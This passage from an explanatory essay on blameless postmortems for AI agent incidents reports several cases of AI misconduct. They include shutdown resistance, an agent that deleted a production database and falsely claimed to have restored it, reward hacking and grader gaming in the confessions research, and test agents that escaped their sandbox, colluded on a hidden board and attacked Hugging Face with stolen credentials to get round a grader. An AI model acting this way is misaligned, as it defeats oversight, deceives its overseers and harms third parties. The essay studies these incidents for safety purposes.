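The 7% is less alarming than it looks because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance, including an attempt to submit the answers early. When the model didn't comply despite the advance warning, its visible reasoning always mentioned finishing the task or saving its progress. Two OpenAI models, o3 and o4-mini, also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each. Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that conflicting instructions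 explained the behaviour better than a survival drive did. By the formula above, the results without failures still allow a failure rate of about 0.3% for Gemini and 0.6% for each OpenAI model, and the two researchers accept that more runs might turn up failures.

A commenter on the post objected that an explicit instruction can suppress a behaviour without showing what produced it. A model might still infer that avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal, and just give more weight to the instruction. That's a fair point about motives, but the experiment is useful in a postmortem even if the motive is unsettled, because the integrator learns which change to the instructions altered the outcome. The developer has more reason to care about the motive, since the next incident may arise in a situation where nobody thought to write an instruction.

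Wording also matters a lot. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's own clarified instructions in their test and found that they worked less well than the ones they had written themselves, though both seem clear to a human reader. Palisade's paper, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Models were consistently less likely to obey the instruction to allow shutdown when it was in the system prompt than in the user's message, which surprised Palisade. An integrator who moves a safety rule into the system prompt to give it more weight should therefore test whether it has that effect.

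The same approach could test the Replit agent's explanation for deleting the database. *Position* (2026), a paper on making language models more self-consistent, describes how to test visible reasoning by changing the factor that the model's reasoning treats as decisive and checking whether the behaviour changes as the reasoning implies. Replit could recreate the ninth day's work on a disposable database and run it a thousand times with an empty query result and a thousand times with a normal one. If the agent deleted data in thirty of the runs with an empty result and two of the runs with a normal one, reviewers could change the empty result's label from "potential" to "known". If the numbers were about equal, they could drop the "panic" explanation and look for another.

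### Automated failure attribution

Somebody first has to find the right moment in the transcript, which can take a long time. In Anthropic's four incidents, the model actively worked for between 10 and 34 hours per run. Researchers have therefore tried to automate the search.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset built from the logs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each of 184 failures, annotators recorded which agent was responsible, which step contained the decisive error, and why. Researchers can give a language model one of these logs, ask it which agent and step caused the failure, and compare its answer with the annotators' labels.

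*DoVer* (2025) re-examined the dataset and found that some of the labels were uncertain. If agents try one strategy, fail and then try another, a reader can reasonably identify more than one step as the failure. The automated method also became more accurate when its prompt included the guidance the human annotators had followed, so part of its apparent error was a disagreement about what to look for. *DoVer* argues for testing a suspected cause by intervening in the run, since reading the log can't establish the cause.

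A later dataset, Who&When Pro, avoids the labelling problem by creating the failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), the dataset starts with successful runs, inserts one controlled error into each and keeps only the runs that then fail. The cause is therefore known in all 12,326 cases. There are 18 kinds of error, from faulty perception to poor coordination between agents.

That tests the software fairly, but the failures are simpler than real ones. Each has exactly one decisive error by design, while the loss at PocketOS required several conditions together. A tool for finding the responsible agent and step might correctly identify the deletion request at PocketOS. But it isn't designed to report the token's permissions or Railway's set-up process, because neither is a step in the transcript. Automated attribution reintroduces the idea of a single root cause, narrowed to one agent and step,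 so reviewers should use it to decide which pages of the transcript to read first, then ask what made that step possible.

### Protected reporting for a model

Training can make a model less likely to report its mistakes, much as fear of punishment does with people. If a model gets a higher score for an answer that looks right than for one that reveals a shortcut, it can learn not to mention the shortcut.

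OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an attempt to remove that pressure. After the model answers, a system message asks it for a confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. The model can therefore cheat on a task, report the cheating, and still collect both rewards.

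In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote sentences of other lengths and put "(12)" or "(18)" after each, which can fool an automatic grader that counts poorly. In the confession, the model reported that the counts were wrong.

Barak and colleagues argue that reporting honestly is usually an easier way for a model to earn the confession reward than fooling the confession grader. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a hard programming task and a 50% chance of tricking the task's grader. Cheating then earns more reward on average. But once the model has cheated, it can easily prove that it did by pointing to the trick. If the confession grader accepts an honest report more than half the time and a false one half the time, honesty earns more reward on average. OpenAI tested this by training a model with a weak grader for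 both its main answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the grader in its main answers, while its confessions became more accurate.

Across tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, OpenAI reports a 4.4% probability that the model broke an instruction and then didn't confess. As worded, that is a share of all answers, including those where the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in half of its answers, it would have failed to confess in 8.8% of those. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says the training was small in scale.

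Taylor and colleagues also classify most such methods as early-stage. A commenter on *Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance* doubts that its argument will hold for more capable models. An honest report of cheating is easy to verify, but a false report that everything is fine is as hard to check as the original work. A model that could predict which false reports would go undetected would have no incentive to report honestly.

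A more immediate limitation for blameless postmortems is that confessions can miss unintentional errors. OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not detected its mistake. Many agent accidents are of this kind. An agent that cancels the wrong job because the names are similar has nothing to confess, because it has not detected the error. A confession also covers only the topics its format includes, and Barak and colleagues suggest that visible reasoning is better at revealing problems nobody thought to ask about.

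The protection also has limits. OpenAI doesn't hold a confession against the model during training, but a developer that learns of a bad habit from confessions will want to train it away. If it did so by penalising the answers the model had confessed to, the model would in effect be punished for confessing. Hospitals face a similar conflict when a manager reads a confidential report and recognises who wrote it.

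Confessions might still be useful as a routine record. An integrator could ask for one at the end of every run and store it with the transcript, before anyone knows whether the run did harm. The surveyors' agent might have reported in its confession that it hadn't confirmed the sixty-one folders were duplicates. The office manager could then have checked them while the storage company still had the files.

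## Who investigates

Anthropic was investigating itself when it re-ran its models and searched its transcripts. This is common because the company that trained or ran an agent usually has the best evidence about its behaviour. An outside investigator has less reason to be lenient, but may see only what the company agrees to show.

Hugging Face, OpenAI, and a small team from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research published separate accounts of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. Each account contains something important that the others lack.

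### The break-in

OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use. The other was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and that it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent receives a known flaw in a program and has to turn it into a working attack.

The agents ran in isolated environments, without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on released models. They had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages through an internal service. Agents found previously unknown flaws in that service and escaped through it. They also used it to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message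 board between 8 and 13 July, and that roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents used login details that Hugging Face's customers had left exposed online, along with flaws in the company's own systems, to run commands on its live servers and copy private data.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) came out on 16 July, before anyone knew whose agents had carried out the intrusion. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion with the help of AI, then used AI agents to work through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. Its staff first tried leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked requests that contained real attack code, so they ran an open-weight model on their own machines. Hugging Face closed the flaws, replaced the stolen credentials and told the police. It suggested that the attacker was using either a commercial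 model with its safeguards defeated or an open-weight model without restrictions, and didn't mention the possibility of a test that had escaped from a leading AI company.

OpenAI read the post and contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that OpenAI's agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials because of the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server.

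In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally and didn't mention any earlier warnings. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, soon asked OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. By the end of July, Hugging Face had published a 23-page report with contributions from OpenAI, Fortune (2026) reports. That was close to a joint postmortem, but OpenAI left most of its own account for a technical report in August.

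### The missed signals

The August report shows that people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble long before the break-in.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no response |
| 27 June | A security alert led on-call staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network | Advised that the run didn't need to stop |
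| 5 July | The service had crashed under the agents' activity, and responders found that an intruder had administrator control of it | Took it offline, then blocked the routes they knew about |
| 7 July | Replacement service running | Resumed the cybersecurity tests |
| 19 July | Another alert, about unusual use of internal accounts | Stopped ExploitGym the same day |
| 20 July | Hugging Face's credentials among the agents' files | Told Hugging Face |

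Agents were back on the internet by 8 July, a day after the tests resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face on 11 July. In late July, The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* could report only that at least a week had passed between the first bad behaviour and OpenAI's discovery of the link. According to the later timeline, that discovery came almost eight weeks after the internal team's observation in May.

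The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a similar pattern in her 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision*. NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* on a cold morning in 1986, and all seven astronauts died after a rubber seal failed in a booster rocket joint. Hot gas had damaged these seals on earlier flights, although the design allowed for no such damage. Each time, engineers analysed the damage, found reasons to think the seals would hold and accepted the risk. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to treat a departure from the standard as normal because nothing terrible has followed from it so far. In her account, the engineers and managers mostly followed their procedures, and each decision was a small step from the one before.

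The decision of 27 June could fit this pattern. People expect agents in a hacking test to probe things, so an alert about probing may have looked like a sign that the test was working. But people can only get used to a deviation they know about, and OpenAI hasn't shown that the same staff saw each signal. Another of Vaughan's terms, structural secrecy, may fit OpenAI better. It describes the way an organisation's divisions keep information from people who need it. On-call staff had identified a message board by 27 June, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about it or how much the communication mattered.

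The two explanations call for different solutions. Staff who have grown used to bad behaviour need a fixed limit that they can't reinterpret each time, while those who never heard about it need a shared record of earlier warnings.

A blameless review would need detailed accounts from several groups:

- The team that saw the message board in May could explain whom they told, and whether OpenAI had an obvious place to report an agent that had broken its limits without doing visible damage.
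- The on-call staff could describe what the alert showed, what they thought the agents could reach, whether they knew about the observation in May, and whether they had the authority to stop a run. They could also say what stopping it would have cost.
- Whoever approved the restart on 7 July could explain what made the fixes look sufficient, and whether anyone expected the agents to search for another way out.

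The on-call staff would probably pass the substitution test, since another engineer with the same alert and the same idea of a hacking test might well have let it run. They are also the obvious people to blame, so a reviewer would have to protect them before asking for a candid account. OpenAI doesn't name them, but it doesn't explain their reasoning either. It says that its August report focuses on technical lessons and that it is still reviewing separately how it responds to such incidents. It concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

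One of OpenAI's planned repairs would address the decision in June. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity when they receive a serious alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it's false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. The engineers who opposed the *Challenger* launch felt that managers wanted the opposite, proof that the launch was unsafe.

OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI made the claim after it knew what to look for, and an alert had already reached staff in June without stopping the run. In October, according to METR's *Updates*, one researcher from METR and one from Redwood finished three weeks of testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and reported several new vulnerabilities. These vulnerabilities are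 a reason not to rely on the system alone, though they don't prove that it would have missed this incident.

### What made the agents do it

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a rare combination of three factors: tasks that may have been impossible, models that seldom gave up, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their assignments. It also found that training had rewarded similar behaviour.

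In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and earned the reward. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no setting for this, so it took control of the machine and changed the time that way. OpenAI's later review found that this kind of probing and the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents both became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model.

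The research model was also in training while a message board and an unintended route to the internet were open. The signal in May was therefore a chance both to close a security hole and to stop a model from practising the behaviour. OpenAI hasn't measured how much that practice contributed.

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no model had ever solved. Yet these unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

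Suppose that the agents discussed 100 different tasks. Then 93 came from the 198 unsolved tasks, so agents discussed about 47% of that group. The other 7 came from the remaining 700, so agents discussed 1% of those. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up:

(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47.

The assumption of 100 tasks doesn't affect the result, because the total cancels out. The 93% is rounded, so the true figure could be anywhere between about 44 and 51.

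That is a very large difference, but it doesn't prove that impossible tasks caused the break-in. An agent that has solved its task has little reason to ask for help, so unsolved tasks would dominate the discussion no matter what led agents to the message board. Agents on unsolved tasks also keep working longer, and OpenAI found that agents with more time to reason were more likely to join the board. A very hard but solvable task might have had the same effect, in which case removing the impossible tasks wouldn't be enough.

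An unsolved task isn't necessarily impossible. ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of its tasks, or roughly 270 to 360, can't be solved with the flaw the agent is supposed to use. Some of these presumably count as solved because a model reached the answer another way.

An impossible task also can't have been enough by itself. METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. If there were 20,000, spread evenly across the tasks, about 4,400 would have had an unsolved one, far more than the roughly 1,200 that used the message board. A better test would give the same model solvable and unsolvable versions of similar tasks, with equal time and no message board, and count how often it went outside its limits. A second round could add the message board. When the attack began, 533 agents had been active on the board for at least four hours. METR found that more than 90% of them quickly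 joined in, which suggests that the other agents' influence mattered a great deal.

METR and OpenAI also describe the agents' aim differently. According to OpenAI's reports, the agents broke into Hugging Face to find solutions to the test. METR concluded that they were mainly looking for clues about how OpenAI would score it. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and assumed that a grader would also check how they had obtained each answer, and they attacked Hugging Face partly to get around that check. As METR understands it, OpenAI's version had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers and received full marks.

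Hiding the solutions better wouldn't have removed that motive, but telling agents accurately how the test works might have, and so might giving them credit for showing that a task can't be done. OpenAI's account alone wouldn't have led a reader to either of these last two repairs, which is a good argument for having a second investigator.

### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI invited Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood to investigate at its offices. They were going to stay for two days, but after they pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They interviewed nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full visible reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

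The return visits made a big difference because OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which would have left out agents that used the board for other purposes. The later set came from a simpler search for any agent that had used the main board. To check for gaps, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript each came from. They concluded that their transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This check would also have made it harder for OpenAI to hide a misleading selection.

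OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the observation in May and the events of 19 July, when agents gained extensive control over some of OpenAI's own research systems. The agreement listed seven questions about the models, their instructions and their behaviour. It excluded whether the safeguards had worked, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI had investigated and whether its planned repairs would help. The investigators therefore had no mandate to ask why on-call staff had let the run continue.

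OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. It limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so the investigators paraphrased the rest of the more than a hundred in the private version of the report. METR was free to describe the terms of its engagement, and it says OpenAI removed nothing else important to its conclusions without an explanation in the text. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

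It needed that access because there was so much material. Many transcripts ran to several million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A million tokens is about 750,000 words, which would take a person around 50 hours to read. The investigators had AI agents read the transcripts for them and checked what they could.

The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the incident. They made serious mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One analysis didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description. METR saw no sign that the analysis agents had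 lied, but says it might not have noticed if they had.

### The case against an invited investigator

Critics object that the investigators couldn't run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and says its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was sensible containment, but it also ruled out re-runs, which in Anthropic's case showed how misleading a single transcript could be. Critics also consider it unacceptable to analyse an incident using a model that took part in it, especially when the agents cooperated to get around their limits.

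METR answers the second objection by saying that people couldn't have analysed so much material in the time available. That's true, but the time limit was a choice. A longer investigation could have used a different company's model for part of the analysis and compared the results.

A more basic problem is that METR depends on AI companies for access. In a footnote, METR acknowledges that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next incident. It says this concern affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and METR made changes to emphasis and tone as well as corrections.

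METR deserves credit for admitting this, and its worry is reasonable. A company that lets outsiders read a thousand transcripts will look worse than one that lets them read none, just as Edmondson's best-led hospital units seemed to make the most errors. Companies that expect to be embarrassed will stop inviting outsiders. But readers can't tell which sentences METR would have written more harshly if it didn't need to be invited back.

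The terms also vary from one review to the next, even at the same company. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), another METR review, states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) lacks most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic removed it in November, saying it could help competitors. METR was allowed to disclose the removal and describe what was missing. A veto is worse than a disclosed redaction, because readers may never learn that a vetoed report existed.

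The critical blog post *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public* argues that it was fortunate the agents hacked Hugging Face, because outsiders would otherwise never have learned about the failures inside OpenAI. That is probably right about the earlier signals. When agents damage only their developer's systems, no outside victim can publish a report or ask questions, so the developer alone decides whether anyone investigates.

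### The transport board's powers

The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the Uber crash in Tempe, has authority from Congress to investigate certain accidents without being invited. It can inspect records and equipment and issue subpoenas, which courts can enforce. It isn't part of the Department of Transportation, so it can criticise regulators as well as companies.

The board still needs help from people who know the equipment. Under its party system, it can invite the companies involved to supply engineers who help to establish the facts, but it keeps out lawyers and insurers. The companies may submit their own proposed findings, but the board does its own analysis and decides the probable cause. It can also remove a company that breaks the rules. In 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash in California for publishing information before investigators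 had checked it. (Tesla said that it had chosen to withdraw.)

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | National Transportation Safety Board |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the investigation | OpenAI, by inviting them | The board |
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI chose the dates, and both sides agreed the questions | The board |
| Records | Whatever OpenAI agreed to supply | Inspection rights and subpoenas |
| Witnesses | Nine researchers, with OpenAI's consent | Anyone relevant, by subpoena if necessary |
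| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | The board decides, with legal protection for trade secrets |
| Time | Six days on site, with a report four weeks after the agreement | About 20 months for the Tempe crash |
| Follow-up | None agreed | Public recommendations, whose progress the board tracks |

The difference in scope matters most for a blameless postmortem. In Tempe, the board looked beyond the car and its driver to how Uber staffed and supervised its tests. A similar investigation at OpenAI would have covered the on-call staff's workload, their instructions and the pressure to resume testing.

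However, the board can't force anyone to follow its recommendations, and it relies on companies for much of its technical knowledge. It's also slow compared with AI development. A report on the Hugging Face incident that took 20 months would appear in March 2028, by which time OpenAI would probably have replaced both the models and the systems that ran them. The board partly makes up for this by publishing preliminary facts early, as it did about two months after the Tempe crash.

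With compulsory powers, METR would also not have had to worry about being invited back. But such powers can't make people candid. A frightened witness can answer a subpoena accurately and still leave out the most useful details. The board's promise not to assign blame encourages candor, as do limits on using its conclusions in court.

In the United States, Congress has come closest to using such powers on the Hugging Face incident. Senator Josh Hawley planned a subcommittee investigation and sent OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 16 questions to answer by 1 October, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Altman declined an invitation to the hearing on 30 September (Yuqing Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). METR's president, Chris Painter, attended and told senators that policymakers need reliable facts about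 how AI systems have behaved (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*). A hearing can put pressure on a company to supply those facts, but it is too short for senators to review a thousand transcripts, and an on-call engineer is unlikely to speak freely in front of cameras.

### METR's proposals

On 28 July, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI, METR published its own proposals for investigating incidents like this one. It wants AI companies to keep systematic records of cases in which agents act against people's intentions and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them closely. In May, METR had described 44 such cases in a report covering agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

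According to The Decoder, METR proposes that investigators first examine the agents' behaviour: which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents' reasoning changed, whether they deceived anyone or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Investigators would then look for the origin of the behaviour in training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would address it.

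The investigation at OpenAI met only some of METR's conditions.

| What METR proposed | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to recreate events | About 1,300 transcripts, many with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
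| Ideally, retraining without parts of the data to see what changes | Outside the scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site |

METR had accepted that a narrower first investigation could establish basic facts quickly, and its work at OpenAI is best understood as an investigation of that kind. Within about five weeks of OpenAI's first statement, the public had a detailed outside account of what the agents did. But a preliminary report is most useful when a full report follows, and OpenAI was not committed to one.

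The proposals concentrate on the model and its training, and give little attention to the people who were supposed to supervise it. An investigator with everything on METR's list might still never ask who heard about the message board in May. METR would also be an obvious candidate to carry out these investigations, so it has an interest in the proposals. That isn't a reason to reject them, but other organisations should be able to do the work too, partly so that no single investigator depends so heavily on a few companies' goodwill.

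METR's next agreement gave it broader access. Anthropic and Irregular had first reviewed their own incidents together, so neither reviewer was independent. In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate separately for eight weeks, with an extension if both sides agreed. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, so it could look for the kind of earlier signals that the date limits on its OpenAI investigation excluded. Anthropic's employees are also allowed to share confidential information with METR.

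METR's list of updates included no findings from this investigation by early November, but the OpenAI report is also missing from the list. Permission to talk to employees could be more valuable than the extra weeks, because the people who set up the tests would know how Anthropic and Irregular came to misunderstand each other about the internet connection.

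## Public databases of AI incidents

Few agent accidents will ever get an investigation like METR's at OpenAI. For most, the only lasting public account is an entry in an incident database, which an editor or a piece of software compiled from the news. Engineers and officials will probably both start with these entries. The entries can often help an engineer find out whether an agent has wiped a live database before, but an official can't use them to work out how often that happens.

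### The main collections

Sean McGregor started the AI Incident Database with sponsorship from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group. According to Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) in *From Incidents to Insights*, aviation was the model because incident reporting had helped make flying much safer. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) explain in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that the editors also drew on CVE, a catalogue that gives each known software security flaw its own number.

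| Collection | Who runs it | What it admits | How entries arrive | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Responsible AI Collaborative | Alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated | The public submits reports and editors review them | Numbered up to 1618 by the end of July 2026 |
| AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | OECD | Incidents and hazards, as the OECD defines them | Software groups news articles and language models classify them | About 18,100 in October 2026 |
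| AIAAIC Repository | AIAAIC, an independent group | Sudden events that become public and cause, or could cause, harm | The public submits reports and editors review them | Hundreds in 2025 |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | MIT AI Risk Initiative | Whatever the AI Incident Database has admitted | Language models label the database's reports | 1,600 |

The OECD's monitor is about 11 times as large as the AI Incident Database, mostly because its news supplier processes more than 150,000 articles a day, while the AI Incident Database relies on people to read incoming reports.

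An entry in the AI Incident Database has a title, a short description, a date, the alleged developers, deployers and injured parties, the systems involved and the news reports it is based on. Atherton and McGregor (2026) explain in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* that entries record public allegations and aren't rulings on every factual claim, so many titles include "reportedly" or "allegedly". The OECD's entries have a machine-written summary, a machine-written explanation of why the event counts as an incident or a hazard, and labels for the industry, the people affected, the type of harm and the system's task.

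The MIT tracker adds labels but no new incidents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, a language-model system built by Arcola AI sorts each incident by cause, type of risk and severity, among other things.

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), run by the non-profit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, lists weaknesses in AI systems, whether or not they have hurt anybody. It also follows the CVE model. Listing weaknesses suits postmortems in one way, because a weakness that causes fifty accidents is still one entry. But the weakness at PocketOS was a combination of a model, a token and a host's deletion rules, which is hard to list as a flaw in any one product.

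### Where to find agents

None of these collections is only about agents. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026 by theme, with 11 in a group for agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse. Judging by their titles, at least six of the 11 involve attackers or fraudsters, including a ransomware operator, so a blameless postmortem wouldn't suit them. Incident 1542, also in this group, is clearly relevant here. An agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, despite her commands to stop.

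Some smaller collections are more specialised. For *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched public sources for real cases of scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its users or developers don't share. They looked for real cases because laboratory tests may produce behaviour that never occurs in ordinary use. Most accidents, such as cancelling the wrong job because two names look alike, fall outside this definition because they involve nothing covert.

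AgentRisk, an anonymous website, has the most promising format. Its entries list possible safeguards, each rated for effectiveness. These are closer to a postmortem's action items than anything in the larger databases. But readers can't tell who wrote the ratings or what they were based on, so the safeguards are useful mainly as suggestions.

### One deletion in two databases

The PocketOS deletion is in both the AI Incident Database, as *Incident 1469*, and the OECD's monitor. The table compares the two entries' coverage of questions that a postmortem would have to answer.

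| Question | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| When did it happen? | 24 April 2026 | Entry dated 27 April |
| Which companies were involved? | Cursor and its maker Anysphere, Anthropic, PocketOS and Railway | Cursor, Anthropic and PocketOS |
| Who was harmed? | PocketOS, its customers and car-rental businesses | PocketOS and its customers |
| How bad was it? | Disruption, after which Railway helped recover the data | A 30-hour outage and "significant data loss" |
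| Which model was it? | Claude Opus 4.6, without settings | Claude Opus 4.6, without settings |
| What could the agent reach? | A broad token, without who created it or why | Not covered |
| What were its instructions? | A task in the staging environment | A "routine task" |
| What did it write before it acted? | Not covered | Not covered |

The AI Incident Database's short description mentions the token, so it covers permissions better than one might expect. Neither its entry nor the OECD's covers the standing instructions, the harness or the agent's reasoning. The OECD's summary attributes the deletion to the agent "misinterpreting a routine task", but gives no evidence. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), one of three articles attached to Incident 1469, the agent had run into a credential mismatch and tried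 to fix it, which is a more useful lead for an investigator than a misunderstanding.

Cyber Security News dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday. The database's editor recorded the 24th, evidently after checking the date. The OECD's entry has more serious errors. It still refers to the loss of reservations and customer records, although Railway restored the data. It also puts PocketOS under "Real estate", presumably because the articles described a rental business.

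The same thing happened with the Replit deletion. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* is nearly right, since it attributes a delay in recovery to the agent's false claim about restoring the data. Perhaps the OECD's software summarised the first articles and nobody revised the summary. Two entries are too few to estimate an error rate, but anyone using the monitor to judge how severe agent accidents are should check what happened afterwards.

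The form of a record also affects who appears responsible. The AI Incident Database summarizes each event in a sentence naming who developed the system, who deployed it and who was harmed. Railway was neither developer nor deployer, so the sentence omits it, even though Railway admitted two weaknesses and changed its product. Its service appears only in the description and in a list of "AI systems", although it isn't an AI system. The sentence names Jer Crane and his company as deployers. Crane had already published an account under his own name, so this did him little extra harm, but a record that names deployers could expose an employee who hadn't chosen to speak publicly.

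The three attached reports all come from news sites, and the editor's note links to Crane's account. Railway's own post isn't linked, so a reader who follows every link will get the customer's explanation but not the host's.

### Accidents that never reach the news

AIAAIC's definition requires that an incident become public, and the other collections have the same limit in practice. Richards and colleagues found that both AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database draw mainly on news and trade media, and the OECD's monitor draws only on these sources. The PocketOS incident is in the databases because the company's founder wrote a long, angry post that journalists picked up. If a company restored its data and told nobody, its incident would be missing.

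In a case from September 2026, researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous ten years. The researchers reconstructed deleted pages from the wiki's edit history. OpenAI then acknowledged that it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The European Commission had received a report from OpenAI but wouldn't say when, according to Fortune (2026). So a regulator may have known about the incident when no public database could have listed it.

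Near misses are even less likely to appear, although the databases accept them. The AI Incident Database covers "near harm", and its Incident 8 concerns self-driving Uber cars that ran red lights. It also collects "issues", its name for what the OECD calls hazards. But newspapers have little reason to cover an accident that didn't happen. If the surveyors had restored their folder in time, nobody outside the firm would have heard about the incident.

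### What counts as one incident

In January 2026, scammers reportedly used an AI-generated picture of a Florida couple's missing puppy to ask them to pay a fake vet bill. In April, another Florida family got a similar request about their missing dog. The AI Incident Database gave each case its own incident number. In the same batch, it assigned a single number to more than 8,000 Discord users whom an automated moderation system reportedly banned by mistake. Adding these incidents together gives a total with no clear meaning, although each numbering decision is reasonable by itself, since reporters covered the dogs separately and the bans together.

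Paeth and colleagues, who edit the database, describe several versions of this problem. Some harms have no clear start or end. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, an algorithm contributed over several years to false accusations of fraud against families, some of whom lost their children to foster care. An editor could record this as one incident or as a separate incident for each family. Other harms spread so widely that no one can identify a single victim, as when a recommendation system promotes false claims about an election.

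Multiplicity, as the editors call it, matters most for agents because thousands of customers use the same model in the same harness, so the same mistake can recur many times. The database records these repeats as "variants". A variant is an event with the same causes, similar harms and the same AI system as an incident already listed. Editors attach it to that incident, and it needs no outside news report. This is a sensible design for learning because it shows that a fault is recurring without inflating the list. But someone has to know that the causes are the same, and public reports tend to lack that information.

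Companies can disagree about what counts as one incident even when they have the records. Anthropic counted three incidents in its tests with Irregular, while Irregular considered the disclosures part of one issue. Counting runs would give six. Sidhu and colleagues list agreeing on a common unit as an open problem. Until that happens, a database should at least state which unit it uses and give the number of affected people or systems separately.

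### Several sets of labels

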